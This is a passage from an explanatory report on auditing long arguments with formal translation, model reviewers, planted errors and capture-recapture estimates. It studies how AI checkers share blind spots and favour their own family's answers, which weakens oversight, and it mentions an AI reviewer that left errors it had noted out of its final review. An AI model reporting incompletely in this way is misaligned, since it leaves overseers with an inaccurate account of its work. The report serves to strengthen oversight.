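LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error, a false alarm rate of 20% on whole arguments. It marked another four as incomplete, which brings the rate to 27%. Guo and colleagues report that LeanSide very rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof.

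The results for single steps show where the errors came from.

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 1,038 | 117 |
| Not translated faithfully | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
| Translated faithfully but misjudged | 40 of 1,020 (4%) | 1 of 95 (1%) |

LeanSide almost never passed a wrong step that it had translated faithfully. The one exception was a step it misclassified as a repetition of a known fact, and it doesn't check such repetitions.

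The translation was the weaker part, and it failed about ten times as often on wrong steps as on correct ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. Lean would not accept the statement, and the translator corrected the slip despite an instruction to keep the student's meaning. If all 22 mistranslated wrong steps then passed, the step-level miss rate would be about 20% instead of 1%.

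At a 4% false alarm rate, a sound 200-step argument would get about eight false alarms. Guo and colleagues used fast, inexpensive models so that students would not have to wait, and they expect stronger models to raise fewer false alarms.

### What a failed step can mean

When Lean rejects a translated step, the cause may be in the argument, in the translation or in the available library. LeanSide's failures included all of these:

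- A student's reasoning was wrong. One had overlooked a condition in the problem, and the error message pointed to it.
- The translation was wrong. A student might write $P = U\Sigma V$ without stating that the letters stand for matrices, and the system could treat them as ordinary numbers.
- A result was missing. LeanSide relied on a collection of small lemmas built around the expected solutions, so it could fail to prove a valid step in an unusual one.

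When a step fails in Lean, an auditor can usually narrow down the cause. It makes sense to read the formal statement first, because if its meaning differs from the text's, the Lean result doesn't apply to the text. If the statement is faithful, a model can try to prove it false or find a counterexample. If neither attempt succeeds, the auditor can add the standard theorem that the step seems to need as an explicit assumption. If the step then passes, only the added theorem needs checking. If it still fails, the auditor should leave it open, as in Sun's stepwise reviews, rather than count it as an error.

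A step that passes can also be misleading. Lean confirms that the claim follows from the material the prover was allowed to use, which may have little to do with the author's reason for it. In the earlier argument about 97, for example, Lean could confirm by ordinary arithmetic that 97 is prime, and the bad inference would pass.

This happened in the LeanSide study. One student found that a verified step was true only because both sides of an equation reduced to zero. In another case, the prover had used the proof's conclusion to justify one of the steps leading to it. The students noticed these problems by reading the comments in the Lean code, which few of them would have opened on their own.

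### Comparing the translation with the text

Someone still has to judge whether a translation is faithful. Translating the Lean code back into English makes this easier for people who can't read Lean, but Bastounis and colleagues object that the English version may be unfaithful too, and that someone still has to compare it with the original. Both objections are correct, but the first problem seems small in practice. The translation back into English contributed to only four of the 40 unfaithful steps in the LeanSide study.

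The students judged fairly well whether a translation was faithful, agreeing with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 of 87 revisions, they noticed a mistake of their own because the translation differed from what they had written, so even an unwanted correction can help a reader who notices it.

Students paid most attention to the steps marked as errors. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the system had marked the step as correct, and their later revisions were unproductive. They also knew what they had meant, whereas an overseer reading a machine's argument has only the text.

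Models could do much of the comparing, but they have also failed badly at it. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It relied mainly on other models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One could find no accurate statements among those the project counted as formalised in one book. Another found that the parts of algebraic geometry the project had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on parts of the project, not a systematic audit, but it should not have taken an expert to notice errors that common.

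Better tests of such checks are becoming available. *FaithformBench* (2026) includes Lean versions of single reasoning steps from four translation models, partly so that developers can test automatic verification. An auditor can also run a simple test by planting a few errors in a copy of the argument, as Gui and colleagues did, and checking whether the translation preserves them.

Outside mathematics, stepwise translation is most promising for arguments that apply written rules. Guo and colleagues suggest tax, where each step might apply one rule to a taxpayer's income or deductions, but they have not tested this. The translator would have to interpret legal language as well as the argument, so a step could fail because the translator misread the rule, even if the argument is sound.

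## Combining checks and estimating what they missed

An overseer can seldom check every step of a long argument thoroughly, and every available check misses some errors. The overseer therefore has to choose where to focus, and then estimate how many errors are left.

### What a sample of steps can find

Suppose 2 of an argument's 400 steps are bad, and a specialist has time to check 100 steps chosen at random. The chance of examining neither bad step is the chance that both fall among the 300 unchecked steps:

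$$\frac{300}{400}\times\frac{299}{399}\approx 0.56.$$

If the specialist also overlooks 20% of the bad steps they examine, the chance of finding neither rises to 64%. To have a 95% chance of examining at least one bad step, they would need to check 311 of the 400 steps.

A random sample is better at showing that an argument isn't full of errors than at showing that it has none. If all 100 sampled steps are sound, the specialist can say with 95% confidence that at most ten of the argument's 400 steps are unsound. That isn't very reassuring if a single error could invalidate the argument.

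Starting with the steps that the conclusion depends on is much more effective than sampling from all the steps at random. Suppose a dependency graph shows that the conclusion depends on 120 of the 400 steps. If both bad steps are among those 120, checking 100 of the 120 leaves less than a 3% chance of examining neither. If only one bad step is among them, the chance of examining it is 83%, compared with 25% for a random sample of 100 from all 400.

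These figures assume the graph is right. If it lacks an arrow, a bad load-bearing step can end up among the 280 steps the specialist never opens, and a random sample would have been better. Extra arrows do less harm. If the graph had wrongly marked 240 steps as load-bearing, the specialist would still have a 42% chance of examining the bad step. With the original 120 marked steps, checking load-bearing steps first beats random sampling unless the graph fails to mark the bad step more than 70% of the time.

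Missing arrows are easy to overlook, even in formal proofs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) warns of this in its title. One way to test a graph is to pick 20 of the supposedly unimportant steps at random and ask whether the conclusion depends on any of them. If it depends on 14 of the 280, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one.

### Adding a second check

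Suppose a reviewer model misses 20% of bad steps and a person misses 30%. If the auditor follows up every flag from either of them, only the bad steps that both miss get through. That is 6% of bad steps if their misses are independent. But if the person misses everything that the model misses, adding the person's check leaves the miss rate at 20%.

Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of errors that both checks miss. If the separate miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, that share is

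$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.4, the combined miss rate in the example is about 13%. The second check catches only a third of what the first one missed, although it catches 70% of bad steps overall. If the two checks are good at catching different errors, the correlation can be negative and the combined miss rate can fall below 6%. This is a reason to pair a program that reruns calculations with a person who looks up sources.

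Requiring both checks to flag a step before acting reduces false alarms, but 44% of bad steps get through if the checks miss errors independently.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a layered check on machine-written proofs of propositions from Euclid. A model flagged errors in 29 proof attempts, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the model had flagged a missing case that the proposition didn't require. The experts also reviewed a random sample of proofs that the model had classified as taking a different route from the human proof. It is worth sampling work that passed the first check, because reviewing only flagged work can't reveal the errors that check missed.

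### Mistakes that language models share

Two models whose mistakes were unrelated would give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question only by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models share wrong answers more often than that. In one collection of results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

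Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using a checker from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different errors.

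Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this was because the similar models were more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

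Newer models still share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2.$$

By this formula, any number of similar judges would be worth at most about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The test counted the majority opinion of 100 people as correct. People disagreed a lot about some items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

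Mathematical answers are less open to dispute. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Some problems seem to defeat every model, and comparing models two at a time understates how often this happens. (A wrong entry in the answer key would look the same, though.)

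Majority voting does badly with repeated reviews by one model, and it can also do badly with different models. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a single dissent can be worth checking.

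### Checking one family's work with another

Models are often poor at checking their own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Results improved most when models checked answers from a different family.

The models may have been judging errors that are hard for anyone to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) adjusted for this difficulty in a study of questions about medical images and hid the source of each answer. Models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

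The size of the effect varies between models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 was 81% accurate at judging its own proofs and 92% accurate on those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored 91% on its own and 89% on o3's. But in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini was worse at rejecting errors in its own answers than in any other model's. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so those errors may just have been subtle.

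Using a second model family is sensible, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs.

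The formula shows why the difference is so small. For checkers that miss 20% and 30% of errors, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the combined miss rate from 12.6% to 10.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting the better checker's miss rate from 20% to 15% lowers the combined rate to 10.4%. When choosing a second checker, an overseer should therefore give accuracy priority over coming from a different model family. Measuring the combined miss rate on errors planted in a long argument would be better still, because these studies used short questions and claims.

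Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests that corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed 30% to 78% of their shared errors. Most of the rest were consistent mistakes, where the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

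### Planting known errors

Planted errors, like those in the *BMJ* experiments, can also help an auditor estimate how many real errors are left. If a check catches 15 of 20 planted errors, its catch rate is 75%. If it also finds 6 real errors, the argument probably had about $6/0.75=8$ real errors, so about two remain.

This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted errors. Catching 15 of them is consistent with a true catch rate from 51% to 91%, so the total could be between about 7 and about 12.

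Software engineers have used this method since the 1970s. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, report an old objection that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. That makes the catch rate look too high and the number of remaining errors look too low.

The kinds of error planted also matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes planted errors such as changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place, or reversing a stated trend. A careful reader can catch these because another part of the paper contradicts them. In OpenAI's withdrawn proof, by contrast, all the later steps relied on the wrong sign. An auditor should therefore carry some planted errors through the steps that depend on them, and include real mistakes from earlier audits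 where possible.

An error missing from an AI reviewer's report may still appear in its working log, so the log is worth checking too. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer reported 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. Reading its log would have recovered some of the others, which it had noted but left out of the final review.

### Comparing two reviewers' lists

We can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any if two reviewers work separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors and reviewer B finds 10, with 8 in common. B found 8 of A's 12, so B seems to catch two-thirds of errors. If B's 10 errors are two-thirds of the total, there are 15 in all. The reviewers found 14 different errors between them, so one is left.

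| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 8 | 4 |
| A missed it | 2 | 1 (estimated) |

In general, if the reviewers find $a$ and $b$ errors, with $c$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{ab}{c}.$$

According to Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, George Pólya suggested this method for proofreading in 1975. Biologists call it *capture-recapture* because they estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. A common version for small numbers adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 14.9 here. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, found that the widely used estimates are often too small.

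The method has worked poorly in software inspections with only two or three inspectors. Briand and colleagues tested it on data from software professionals at NASA, who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The standard estimate was typically 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. No version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions allowed for some defects being harder to find than others.

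An example shows why the simple estimate is too low. Suppose an argument has ten easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds ten errors, and 8.2 of these are found by both. The estimate is $10\times 10/8.2\approx 12.2$. The reviewers have found 11.8 between them, so almost none seem to be left, but 8.2 remain. The overlap is large because both reviewers find most of the easy errors. An error that neither reviewer can recognise has no effect on the estimate.

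Two language models are therefore a poor choice for this method. If one misses 20 of 100 errors, the other misses 30, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, then 13 errors remain undetected, but the formula gives an estimate of fewer than two.

False alarms raise the estimate. If B had also listed ten false errors, the estimate would have doubled to 30. The auditor should confirm every flag before counting it, and count two descriptions of the same error as one. If the flags are all real and the reviewers worked separately, the auditor should treat the result as a minimum.

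Rough estimates can still help an auditor decide whether to keep checking. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated a rule that passes a document when the inspectors have found a large enough share of the estimated errors. The best version made better decisions than never reinspecting, but that is a weak baseline, and the required shares were only 57% and 70%. In the example with easy and hard errors, the reviewers seem to have found 97% of the errors but have found only 59%, so the document would pass even a 95% threshold.

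Walia and Carver (2008) tested the estimates on real defects in student projects in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*. They also found the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect again, although they were too low after one inspection and too high after two. A simpler option is to ask the reviewers how many errors they think remain. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors overestimated how much they had found about as often as they underestimated it.

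### An audit of 400 steps for $1,200

Suppose the case for the reservoir has grown into a 400-step report, and the city will pay $1,200 to audit it. The costs and results below are invented. An auditor's time costs $1 a minute, and a reviewer model can read the whole report for $20. The auditor needs 5 minutes to examine a flag and 10 minutes to check an unflagged step from scratch.

The auditor and the city agree on a stopping rule in advance:

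- Return the report if a load-bearing step fails and the author can't repair it.
- Accept the report when the expected number of load-bearing errors left is below 0.1, which means roughly a 90% chance that there are none.
- If the money runs out first, call the audit incomplete and list the load-bearing steps that nobody has checked.

| Order | Check | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model draws the dependency graph, and the auditor corrects it | $125 | 120 load-bearing steps |
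| 2 | Programs rerun the calculations and compare quotations with their sources | $30 | Three slips, all corrected |
| 3 | The auditor plants 20 errors in load-bearing steps of a copy, and later scores the reviews of it | $150 | The two models together catch 16 |
| 4 | Two models from different families review the original and the copy | $80 | Flags on 25 load-bearing steps of the original |
| 5 | The auditor examines those flags | $125 | Five real errors |
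| 6 | The author repairs the errors, and the models and the auditor recheck the affected steps | $60 | The repairs hold |
| 7 | The auditor checks unflagged load-bearing steps | $630 | 63 steps checked, no new errors |

The graph comes first because it determines which flags are worth the auditor's time. The cheap automatic checks come before the expensive reading.

After the fifth check, the auditor has two estimates of the total number of real errors. The two models together found five. Each found four, including three that both found, so capture-recapture gives a total of 5.3. The models caught 80% of the planted errors, which gives a total of 6.25. The auditor uses the higher estimate, since both models tend to miss the same errors and this makes the capture-recapture estimate too low. The auditor therefore expects 1.25 load-bearing errors to remain among the 95 unflagged steps.

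The last $630 pays for checking 63 of those 95 steps. If the auditor catches 80% of the bad steps they examine, the expected number of errors left falls to 0.59. If errors occur independently, there is then about a 56% chance that none remain. If the auditor catches only 30%, like the reviewers in the *BMJ* experiments, the expected number is still 1.0. Either way, the audit is incomplete, with 32 load-bearing steps left unchecked.

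It has still been better value than reading alone. Reading 120 random steps would have used the whole $1,200 and found about 1.5 of the estimated 6.25 load-bearing errors, even at an 80% catch rate. Drawing the graph and spending the rest of the money on reading load-bearing steps would have found about 4.5.

If the city wants to continue, checking the last 32 steps will cost $320 and reduce the expected number of errors to 0.25. A second person could then check all 95 steps for $950. If that person also misses 20% of errors, independently of the first, the expected number falls to 0.05 and the report passes. If the two checkers' misses instead have a correlation of 0.4, it falls only to 0.13 and the report still fails.
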